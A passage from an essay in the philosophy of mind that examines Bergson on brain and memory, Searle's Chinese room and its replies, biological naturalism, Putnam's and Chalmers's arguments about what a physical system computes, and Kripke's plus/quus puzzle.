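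The realist half of the argument confuses two kinds of dependence. A brain state may need an object to cause it without needing that object to continue existing. Light from a star that no longer exists can still reach someone's eye and affect the brain just as it would if the star existed. Many realists would also reject Bergson's definition of realism, since they think the skull is a real boundary and not just a convenient one. He admits that he doesn't particularly like his definitions and asks readers to treat them as conventions. That is reasonable, but the contradiction then applies only to people whose views fit the definitions.

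Still, the realist half of Bergson's argument is close to what many physicalists now believe. If Putnam's two Oscars think about different liquids although their brains match, then an intelligence that saw only the atoms in their brains could not tell which liquid each was thinking about, and parallelism is false for the content of thoughts. Bergson was right that a brain alone may not determine what a thought is about, though whatever does determine it may still be physical.

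In *The False Problem of Consciousness* (2020), the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin and the philosopher Juan Arnau revive the 1904 argument and direct it at neuroscientists who ask how the brain produces consciousness without asking whether it does. They quote Christof Koch, who in 2004 introduced as a working hypothesis the idea that consciousness emerges from neuronal features of the brain, and they complain that the field has since treated it as established fact. They compare the resulting picture to an Escher print of a gallery that contains itself: the brain generates a world that contains the brain, which generates the world again.

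The regress is a weaker objection than it looks. A street map posted in the street it depicts can mark its own position with a dot, and the dot need not contain a smaller map. Gomez-Marin and Arnau also move between two claims, that the brain produces consciousness and that brain states are equivalent to conscious states. A kettle produces steam without being equivalent to it, so refuting the claim of equivalence would not refute the claim of production. Near the end, they say that matter is by definition devoid of mentality. A physicalist would reject that definition, and anyone who accepts it does not need Bergson's argument.

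### The coat and the nail

They are on firmer ground when they repeat Bergson's warning about what brain damage proves. Bergson observed that a coat falls if the nail it hangs on is pulled out, but the shape of the nail doesn't give us the shape of the coat. In 1904 he made the same point with a machine that stops when it loses a screw, though the screw is not equivalent to the machine. He never disputed that brain injuries disturb the mind. He called the relation solidarity, meaning that the one depends on the other, and he was right that dependence does not establish equivalence. Inferring equivalence from dependence would be a mistake even if the mind were wholly physical, just as it would be a mistake to equate a car's battery with the journey because the car won't run without it.

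Bergson thought that someone who could see everything in a brain would learn about as much of the person's mind as an audience learns of a play by watching the actors come and go, which is nearly everything in a pantomime and almost nothing in a delicate comedy. He held that the brain shows only the part of a thought that is preparing to become movement, so many different thoughts could go with one brain state. Blanco-Pérez (2018), in *Henri Bergson*, wonders whether the reverse might also hold, with various brain states serving for one thought. Physicalists can allow that, as Putnam did with his octopus example. But most of them cannot allow that two people who match physically in every respect, including their surroundings and history, could differ in their thoughts, and Bergson's analogy of the coat and nail gives no reason to believe that they could.

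Experiments can test whether brain activity shares any structure with what a person perceives. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) scanned the visual cortex of two people while they looked at 1,750 photographs, and modelled how each small region responded. They then showed the same people 120 new photographs. From brain activity alone, the model identified the right photograph 92 per cent of the time for one viewer and 72 per cent for the other, where guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. This falls well short of showing that brain activity and perception are equivalent, and a pattern can carry information about a picture without representing it. But the model used features such as the position and orientation of edges, which have no obvious connection with movements the viewers were about to make. So brain activity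 reveals a good deal more than the movements to which Bergson limited it.

### Perception as selection

If brains don't produce images of the world, Bergson has to explain what they are for. He compares the brain to a telephone exchange, which connects calls or delays them and adds nothing to what it receives. In a reflex, a disturbance reaches the spinal cord and comes straight back as a movement. When it passes through the brain, it can take any of many routes to the muscles, or start several movements without completing any. Bergson thinks the two cases differ only in complexity, and that movement doesn't turn into an image at any point in either.

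On Bergson's account, perception takes something away from the world. Every material object acts on every other, in all its aspects at once. A living body lets most of these influences pass through it and holds back the few that concern what it might do. The object then shows the side that interests the body, as if the body had reflected light back onto it. Bergson says that if perception resembles a photograph, the photograph is already taken in the things themselves, at every point of space. He holds that we see a luminous point where it is, and that the point, the light, the retina and the nerves form one system. He therefore thinks that existing and being consciously perceived differ only in degree.

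Bergson considers what would happen if all the nerves that run towards a person's brain and spinal cord were cut. The rest of the universe would hardly change, yet the person's perception of it would disappear. Since the cut stops movements from reaching the centres that prepare a response, he concludes that perception must reflect the body's possible actions. But the cut also stops information from reaching the brain, so someone who thinks the brain builds representations would predict the same result.

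The theory doesn't need an inner picture or an inner spectator to look at it, and it explains why a creature perceives what matters to its way of life. But it has difficulty explaining error. Removing parts of the world can explain why someone misses things, but not why they perceive something that isn't there. When Chisholm's Karl takes a fox for a dog, selecting among the aspects of the fox won't yield a dog. Bergson knew this and attributed illusions to memory. His account of selection describes "pure perception", which exists in theory rather than in fact. Real perception is full of recollections, which can replace what is in front of us.

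Bergson treats dreams and hallucinations in the same way. In these the object is absent but the brain is still present, so philosophers infer that brain activity is enough to produce the image. Bergson answers that memory plays the chief part. He adds that many people born blind have intact visual centres yet never form a visual image. He concludes that the external object must have played its part at least once.

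That may well be true, and it fits a physicalist view on which states get their content from their past causes. But it is a condition on how a brain acquires its abilities. Once a brain has them, its activity on a given night might still be enough to produce a dream.

Electrical stimulation makes the difficulty greater. In *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex*, Brindley and Lewin (1968) describe implanting 80 electrodes over the visual cortex of a 52-year-old woman who had gone blind. Current through a single electrode typically made her see a small spot of light at a fixed place in her visual field, which depended on the part of the cortex stimulated. Bergson held that a luminous point forms its image at the point itself and nowhere else, but here there was no luminous point. He could reply that she was remembering lights she had once seen, but it would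 be strange for the positions of remembered lights to depend on the positions of the electrodes.

Bertrand Russell made a more general criticism in 1912. He thought Bergson had confused the act of knowing with the thing known. When someone sees a cup, the seeing is mental and the cup is physical, but the word "image" covers both, which makes it easy to conclude that they differ only in degree. *Russell Reads Bergson* (Vrahimis 2019) quotes letters in which Russell called Bergson's philosophy "wholly devoid of argument" and later admitted to being mildly ashamed of some of his jokes. Bergson left the reply to his translator, H. Wildon Carr. Murayama's reconstruction shows that the charge of lacking arguments was unfair, and it is not a confusion to hold that we see the cup itself and not a mental copy of it. But Russell's distinction still matters. If we ignore most of a cup's aspects, fewer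 aspects remain, but nobody is yet seeing the cup. Bergson needs to say what makes the remaining part a perception, and calling it a choice or a discernment presupposes the perceiver he was trying to explain.

### Does the brain store memories?

Bergson's replies about illusions, dreams and hallucinations all rely on memory, and they protect his theory only if, as he held, memories are not states of the brain. In his view, the brain helps to call up recollections useful for action, but the past survives without being stored anywhere in the cortex. Some philosophers still defend a similar view. Trumbull, for example, holds in *Memory is not stored in the brain* that memory exists "in time".

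His main evidence came from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Physicians of his day explained it by supposing that particular patches of cortex held the memories of particular words. Bergson pointed out that when aphasia worsens gradually, patients tend to lose words in a grammatical order: proper names first, then common nouns, adjectives, and finally verbs. If each word had its own place in the brain, a spreading injury should destroy words in whatever order it reached them. He suggested that verbs survive longest because they name actions, which the body can mimic, while a proper name is furthest from anything the body can do. He also noted that a patient who can't find a word may suddenly produce it under strong emotion, so the injury can't have destroyed it.

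These observations count against a brain that stores each word in its own patch, and Bergson could fairly say in 1910 that anatomists had begun to abandon that picture. They count much less against storage in general. If many connections spread over a wide area hold each word, damage will weaken all the words together, and those with the fewest links to anything else will fail first. Proper names are probably the clearest example, since little about a person suggests what they are called. When a word comes back under emotion, this shows that the patient had lost access to it, but the word may have been in the brain all along. The grammatical order is also unreliable, since Caramazza and Hillis (1991), in *Lexical organization of nouns and verbs in the brain*, described two patients with particular trouble producing verbs, one mainly in speech and the other mainly in writing.

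For a long time Bergson's defenders could also point out that nobody had found a stored memory. *Is Experience Stored in the Brain?* appeals to these failures, including that of Karl Lashley, who cut away large areas of rats' brains and could not locate what the rats had learned. Since 2012, however, researchers have been able to label the cells that are active while a mouse learns something and switch them on again later.

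Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used mice whose recently active cells in one part of the hippocampus would make a light-sensitive protein unless a drug in their food prevented it. With the drug in place, they put twelve mice in one box for five days and shone light into their brains through a fibre. The light did not make the mice freeze, which mice do when frightened. The researchers then withdrew the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in a different box, so that the cells active during this experience became sensitive to light. They then restored the drug and tested the mice for five more days in the first box, where they had not been shocked, alternating three minutes without light and three minutes with it. The mice now froze more when the light was on.

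The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Twelve mice went through the same procedure without shocks, and the light did not make them freeze, so stimulating this region was not frightening in itself. The light also had no effect on twelve mice that had received shocks but whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. When the researchers labelled cells in a harmless place and gave the shocks elsewhere, reactivating those cells did not cause freezing either, so the effect depended on which experience the cells had been active in.

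Bergson could reply that freezing is a movement, and he always allowed that the brain holds the mechanisms of habitual movement but denied that it holds recollections. The light might have set off a learned bodily reaction, and the cells might support the memory without containing it, as a nail supports a coat. This experiment alone cannot rule that out, because a mouse cannot report what it recalls.

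A later experiment by the same group is harder for Bergson to explain. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, labelled cells while mice explored a harmless box. The next day they shocked the mice in a second box while using light to reactivate those cells. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. They showed no such fear in a third box. The labelled cells could not have stored a habit of freezing, since the mice had no reason to freeze when the cells were labelled. Their activity seems to have stood in for the first box while the mice were somewhere else. Bergson could still insist that the visit to the first box survives in a past outside the brain, but that past contains no shock in the first box. The researchers linked that box to the shocks by reactivating the labelled cells.

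## Did Searle show that a computer program cannot be about anything?

Suppose that a mouse's brain cells can represent a box the mouse has visited. If only the pattern of their activity matters, a computer that reproduced the pattern might represent the box too. But the cells may have some physical power that the computer would lack. John Searle argued for this second possibility. He says that machines can obviously think, because human beings are thinking machines, and that anyone who built a nervous system enough like ours would have built a thinker. He allows that some other chemistry might work too. He denies only that something could think or understand just because it runs the right program.

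Searle rejected what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

### The room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank, a Yale researcher whose group wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a script, a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants.

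Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for handing back certain symbols in response. The rules identify symbols only by shape. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well. He knows what the English stories are about, but not the Chinese ones. To answer the Chinese questions, he follows the rules as a computer would if it ran them as a program. Searle concludes that since doing this doesn't make him understand the Chinese stories, it doesn't make a computer understand them either.

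Other writers had already described people doing the work of a computer. Alan Turing reported in 1948 that he had written a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Searle's version needs only one person, so a reader can ask what it would be like to do all the machine's work.

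In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room thought experiment because a program that could hold a conversation in Chinese was science fiction. People now have such conversations with computers every day, so that objection no longer applies. Searle meant his argument to cover any program, so improvements in programs do not refute it.

Searle's abstract states two propositions and draws three consequences from them:

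1. Certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality.
2. Running a program is never sufficient for intentionality by itself.
3. So the brain cannot produce intentionality just by running a program.
4. Any mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by writing programs. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers.

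Searle assumes the first proposition as an empirical fact. The room is his evidence for the second.

### From form to meaning

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, in which syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what they mean:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it.
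4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor sufficient for them.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle calls the third premise a simple logical truth. It does hold for the formal languages that logicians invent. A logician sets rules for combining shapes and then has to assign the shapes a meaning separately, because the rules don't determine what the shapes stand for.

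A running computer is more than a set of rules. Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument with a recipe: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A recipe is never crumbly, but a cake made from it can be. Likewise, when a computer runs a program, the voltages inside it cause one another to change, and events outside the machine cause some of these changes. Georges Rey adds that the symbols a program manipulates can have meanings even if the programmer specifies what to do with them without mentioning those meanings.

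John Haugeland goes further and argues that we can make sense of a computer executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. That seems too strong, because we can make sense of a lock responding only to the right key without supposing that the key means anything to the lock.

Searle replies that the physical properties of a particular computer are beside the point, because someone could always run the same program on something that lacks them. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, had described how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. This is a good reply to strong AI, since on that view the toilet paper would have to understand Chinese as long as it ran the right program. It is a poor reply to someone who thinks that only some of the machines that run the program would understand.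 A baker who follows a bread recipe with sawdust won't get bread, but other bakers do make bread by following it. (Searle later argued that whether something computes at all depends on an observer, which is a separate challenge.)

### When the man memorises the rules

Ned Block, Dennett and many others have defended the systems reply, according to which the whole system understands Chinese. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scrap paper. On this view, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone, because the man does the job of a computer's central processor, and nobody has to claim that the processor understands Chinese.

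Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and leaves the room to work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system can't understand Chinese either, "because the system is just a part of him".

That last step is a mistake, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A bus has round wheels but isn't round. Jack Copeland's example is that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most of us can't solve such equations ourselves. To rule out understanding in the memorised system, Searle needs a special principle that if any part of him understood Chinese, he would understand it too. But anyone who gives the systems reply denies that principle, and the story of the man outdoors doesn't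 support it.

There is some reason to think that if anybody understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle. David Cole asks what happens when people outside the room ask about more than restaurants, with questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The program's answers won't report Searle's height or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. Cole and Block both compare the result to multiple personality. Haugeland says that Searle is imagining what it would be like to implement another mind, and that we shouldn't expect the person doing this to share that mind's thoughts.

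These replies show that the system might understand even though Searle doesn't, but they don't show that it does. Searle can fairly complain that his opponents' only reason for saying it understands is that its answers are right, and he disputes that right answers are enough. He also thinks their view implies that far too many things have minds. A stomach takes in food, transforms it and passes it on, and someone could describe it as running a program, but it doesn't understand anything.

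In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett accused Searle of making the system sound trivial by describing it as a man and some "bits of paper". He suggested imagining a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He also observed that a person can enjoy a pizza although no part of the person does, so a system can do things that none of its parts do. Searle replied that he had never denied that wholes can have properties their parts lack. He objected that neither the man nor the whole system, however large, has any way of attaching meanings to the symbols.

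This is a better objection than the one about memorising, but it relies on the premise about syntax. That premise leads to Searle's conclusion without the thought experiment, and people who reject it can agree that the man understands no Chinese and still deny the conclusion. Still, Searle reasonably demands that his opponents explain what makes the system's symbols be about hamburgers when nothing in a stomach is.

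### Putting the computer in a robot

One possible answer is that the computer's symbols need a connection with actual hamburgers. In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot, and its symbols are connected to the world through a television camera and through arms and legs that the robot can use to hammer nails or eat.

Searle first observes that anyone who gives the robot reply has conceded that thinking isn't only symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are more squiggles with more rules for handling them. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

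Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the theory that thinking is computation, partly agreed with Searle. In 1980 he accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that a connection between symbols and the world is the wrong kind if it passes through a little man in the head, which doesn't mean that every other kind would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew which kind was right. By 1991 he was making a weaker objection, that a man who deliberately follows the rules isn't running the program at all, because each symbol has to cause the next without anyone in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms.

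Searle imagines himself inside a robot, doing the job of its brain, and describes himself in that role as understanding English. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objects that people understand English, and their brains only make this possible. If she is right, what Searle knows inside the robot is irrelevant to what the robot knows. Neurons in the visual cortex don't know that their signals come from the eyes, and a person can see without knowing that either.

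Searle's answer also seems to require too much. He treats the symbols as meaningless because the man doesn't know what they are connected to. But knowing that a symbol is connected to hamburgers is itself a state about hamburgers. If every such state needed someone inside to know what it was connected to, each piece of knowledge would require another, without end, and brains would fail the test along with robots. Searle would say that brains attach meanings to symbols without needing anyone inside, but he has not shown that a robot's circuits can't do the same.

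This doesn't establish that Searle's robot thinks about hamburgers. Tim Crane suggests that if Searle memorised the rules and went to live among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. He probably would, but he already has a mind that can think about food, so the example doesn't support the case for a robot that starts without one. Stevan Harnad sides with Searle against the systems reply, but he thinks a thinking machine's symbols need sensors and movement to connect them with what they stand for, a requirement now known as the symbol grounding problem. The robot reply leaves open which connections would be enough.

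### Neurons and water pipes

In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. According to this reply, if she understands the story, the machine running the program must understand it too.

Searle replaces the computer with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows a rulebook to open the right valves, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the formal pattern of the neuron firings but leaves out the brain's "causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states".

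Searle now asks us to look at some plumbing and judge that it has no thoughts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he is no longer relying mainly on what he himself would understand. Leibniz asked for a similar judgement when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing one another. Someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would see no more sign of thought. So if this way of judging were reliable, it would also be evidence that brains have no thoughts, yet Searle thinks intentionality comes from brains.

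Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. His waves are far too slow to see. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because they think it uses the wrong kind of computation. But they don't trust our intuitions about what a very large number of simple parts could do together. Dennett thinks speed matters in its own right, since a creature that takes centuries to answer a question isn't intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

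A harder case for Searle is that of a patient, Otto, whose neurons are failing one after another. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside each one, and Searle operates the artificial neurons by radio from his room, making each release the same chemicals at the same moments as the neuron it replaces. The rest of Otto's nervous system works as before, and he talks as he did before. Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar replacement with computer chips, and suggested that on Searle's view the patient would keep talking as usual but eventually stop meaning anything by it.

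Searle was not committed to quite that result. When Haugeland imagined a demon who stimulates a Chinese speaker's neurons for her, Searle agreed that she would still understand Chinese. He thought that help at a low enough level reproduces the causes of understanding instead of merely describing them. He also allowed that silicon might turn out to work in place of neurons in a damaged brain. These concessions are sensible, but they make it important to know which of a neuron's effects a replacement must reproduce, and Searle never specified them.

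### What are the brain's causal powers?

Searle's own theory, biological naturalism, is that neurons cause mental states and that these states are features of the brain. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, admitted that this was very much a minority view. He compared mental states to the liquidity of water, which is a real feature of the water caused by the behaviour of its molecules, even though no single molecule is liquid. He thought intentionality was as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis, and nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk.

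Searle's comparison with milk helps him only if thoughts, like milk, can't be produced by simulating the process that makes them. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* suggests that a simulated calculator does add and multiply numbers. Searle would say that people do the adding and use calculators to help them, so this example also assumes an answer to the question in dispute. An artificial heart is a better example, because it pumps real blood even though it isn't made of living tissue. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. The rule is plausible, but we can't apply it here without knowing whether aboutness depends only on organisation, which is what Searle and his critics disagree about.

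Searle described the fourth statement in his abstract, that a thinking machine must have causal powers equal to the brain's, as a trivial consequence of the first. It is trivial if "equal" means only that the machine must be able to produce intentionality, but then it doesn't count against silicon or water pipes. When Searle calls stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff", he makes a substantial claim about which materials can produce intentionality, and his only evidence is that the alternative sounds absurd. Boden replies that the information neurons carry matters for psychology, not their chemistry.

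Searle also doesn't give us much of a test for whether something has intentional states. He says we credit apes and dogs with them because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of the same sort of stuff as us. That is a reasonable way to think about dogs, but it wouldn't help with Martians, who he allows might think with quite different materials.

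In 1982, Dennett wrote that Searle had conceded that a computer could in principle have all of the brain's "control powers", the powers the brain uses to run a body. Such a computer could make a body behave exactly as a person does, including when she talks about her own thoughts and feelings. Dennett asked what the brain's remaining powers could be, and where their effects would show up. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles.

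Searle was right that two mechanisms can have the same outward effects, but an engineer can open up both locomotives and say how they differ. Searle said neuroscientists would find the difference in the brain, but he didn't specify what they should look for.

Some critics also object that natural selection acts on behaviour, so it could not have favoured real understanding over a mindless imitation that produced the same behaviour. This objection is weaker than Dennett's. Selection acts on whatever mechanisms happen to arise, and understanding may be how animals with brains came to behave intelligently, even if another mechanism could have produced the same behaviour.

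In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives biological naturalism a new defence. He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He leaves room for conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive" (*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*). A shorter version of his case, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize, and Gardels (2026) praised it as rigorous and compelling in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*.

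Seth's critics raise a difficulty that Searle also faced. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks the science of AI consciousness needs a view of this kind, but doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and very simple systems with unexpected abilities, as reasons to doubt that anyone can draw a convincing limit.

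This debate is about consciousness. It bears on aboutness only if something must be conscious, or at least capable of being conscious, to be about anything. Searle came to accept a principle of that sort, but it needs a separate argument. Without it, someone could agree with Seth that no computer feels anything and still think that some computers have states about hamburgers.

### Sheep and milk

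A simple example supports the core of Searle's conclusion without relying on what the man in the room understands. Suppose a program adds one to a total whenever it receives a signal. On one farm, a gate sends the signal each time a sheep goes through, and on another, a tank sends it each time another litre of milk flows in. Both farms run the same program, so the program alone doesn't determine whether the totals are about sheep or milk, if they are about anything.

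So Searle was right that a program by itself doesn't settle what a machine's states are about, and strong AI, as he defined it, is false. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt accept nearly as much. They grant that he refuted the claim that any program able to pass for a person in conversation must understand what it says, but deny that he refuted the more modest claim that a computer can be programmed to understand.

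If Putnam is right about Twin Earth, brains, like programs, are not about anything by themselves, since his two Oscars have matching brains but think about different liquids. Searle rejected this conclusion and continued to hold that meaning is in the head. People who accept Putnam's conclusion can agree with Searle that no program is about anything by itself, and still expect a computer with the right history and surroundings to have thoughts about sheep, if that is how brains come to have them.

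## Is there a fact about what a physical process computes or means?

The example of the sheep and the milk assumed that both farms really were running the same program. Searle made a similar assumption when he described the Chinese room. By 1990 he had rejected that assumption because he believed that nothing in the physics of an object makes it a computer. If he is right, the physical facts don't determine whether a machine contains symbols, let alone what those symbols mean.

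### The word processor in the wall

A carburettor has to be made of materials that can produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Block describes circuits in which two voltages stand for the two digits, and says that an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese would do just as well. Searle argues that if a state counts as a 0 only because someone treats it as one, then any object that is complex enough runs any program. By this argument, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program.

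Searle doesn't say what the pattern is. Putnam had already offered a proof of a similar claim in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. He claims that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

Radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its states in four successive minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we let "A" mean "r1 or r3" and "B" mean "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like an automaton that switches back and forth between A and B. With other labels, the same four states are a countdown from three.

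| Minute | State of the rock | Labels for switching | Labels for a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | 3 |
| 2 | r2 | B | 2 |
| 3 | r3 | A | 1 |
| 4 | r4 | B | 0 |

The same argument works for any object and any automaton without inputs. If running the right automaton of this sort were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation of a theory of mind.

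Some critics object that "r1 or r3" isn't a natural state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that anyone can objectively distinguish natural states from unnatural ones. He objects that the automaton's rule covers more than what happened in those four minutes, since it requires that whenever the system is in A, it *will* go to B. If someone had kicked the rock at the end of the first minute, it might never have reached r2. Putnam argued that each state of the rock determines the next, but his proof takes as given everything that acts on the rock during the following minute.

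Putnam's labels also match only one run of the automaton, but a real implementation has to match the whole rule, including transitions that never occurred. Suppose the automaton has two further states, C and D, and would alternate between them if it started in C. The rock was never in C, and the table doesn't specify what it would have done if it had been.

Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's proof. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, which is a part that goes through its states in order whatever happens outside, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever it is set. We can label the clock's states A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. If the dial is at 1, it is then also true that the rock would have gone from C to D if the dial had been at 2. So any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no inputs, and a great many objects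 have both. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because a person would have acted differently if things around her had gone differently, whereas a wind-up toy has only one path to follow.

Putnam claimed that any system with the right outward behaviour realises every automaton with inputs that behaves that way. He did not claim that rocks realise such automata. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If we add a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, we can label its states so that it counts as the second, although it never tests whether its input is prime.

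To avoid this, Chalmers requires an implementation to have parts. The automaton's state becomes a list of values, a separate region of the physical system has to carry each value, and each region has to affect the others according to the automaton's rule. To meet these conditions through clever labelling alone, every region would need a record of what all the regions had been doing. With three regions, the records triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, which is more than any rock or wall could hold. Chalmers admits that an impossibly large object could still pass his test without running the program, and he suggests also requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition.

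Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence as an automaton on a particular run. That is true, but it isn't enough for computing. A card with "4" printed on it shows the right answer to 2 + 2, and it isn't calculating, because it would also show 4 if the question were 3 + 3. (Whether an unused connection could make a difference to what someone *feels* is harder to say.)

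### Does computing need an observer?

Searle expected a reply along these lines. He thought the wall would probably not count as running WordStar under a tighter definition of computation that required the right causal relations among a program's states. As Preston points out, Searle considered a second argument more fundamental. He argued that computation consists in handling symbols, and that something is a symbol only for someone who treats it as one. He says we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they function as chairs only for people who use them that way.

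This shows less than Searle wants. A rock is a chair only if somebody sits on it, but whether it would hold a person's weight doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Whether one state of a machine would cause another, given a certain input, is also a fact about the machine, and Chalmers's test uses only facts like that. Searle himself says that hearts really pump blood. A computer's pattern of causes isn't less real than that pumping just because many materials could share it.

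Observers seem to have some choice about labels. Suppose a circuit's output is at high voltage only when both its inputs are. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes "and". If high voltage stands for "false", the same circuit computes "or", since its output is then false only when both inputs are. Shagrir asks whether any theory of implementation can rule out one system running several automata at once, and he worries that such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that one object can run several programs and might support more than one mind, but the important point for him is that it can't run *every* program.

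The mechanistic account of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed in most detail, also requires a computer to be a mechanism whose function is to turn some states into others by a rule. The rule must depend on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A pocket calculator has such a function, which is why it can malfunction, but rocks and walls do not. The calculator's job in a larger system may also help settle whether one of its circuits computes "and" or "or". A calculator gets its function from the people who design and use it, so this account answers Searle's argument about brains only if brains can have functions without a designer.

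### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and presented it without endorsing it. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she always meant by "plus" was *quus*:

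- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Define "quus" as a function that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are smaller than 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, since for anyone there is some number larger than any they have added.

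Kripke's sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that he is asking whether "125" is the right answer given what the speaker meant by "plus". He assumes that she remembers everything she ever did, said or felt, so her memory is not in doubt, and asks which of those facts made it true that she meant plus.

She might answer that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But perhaps by "counting" she meant something that differs from counting when a heap has 57 or more things. A mental picture or inner feeling doesn't settle which function she meant, because it could accompany either one. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, thinks this much is beyond dispute. Kripke also rejects an answer based on her dispositions, which are facts about what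 she would have said. Boghossian finds this rejection more important and more controversial.

Her dispositions rule out quus as Kripke first defines it, because she would have said 125 if someone had asked her last year for 68 + 57. The sceptic therefore changes the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts. The new quus matches addition for all numbers small enough that she has some disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them.

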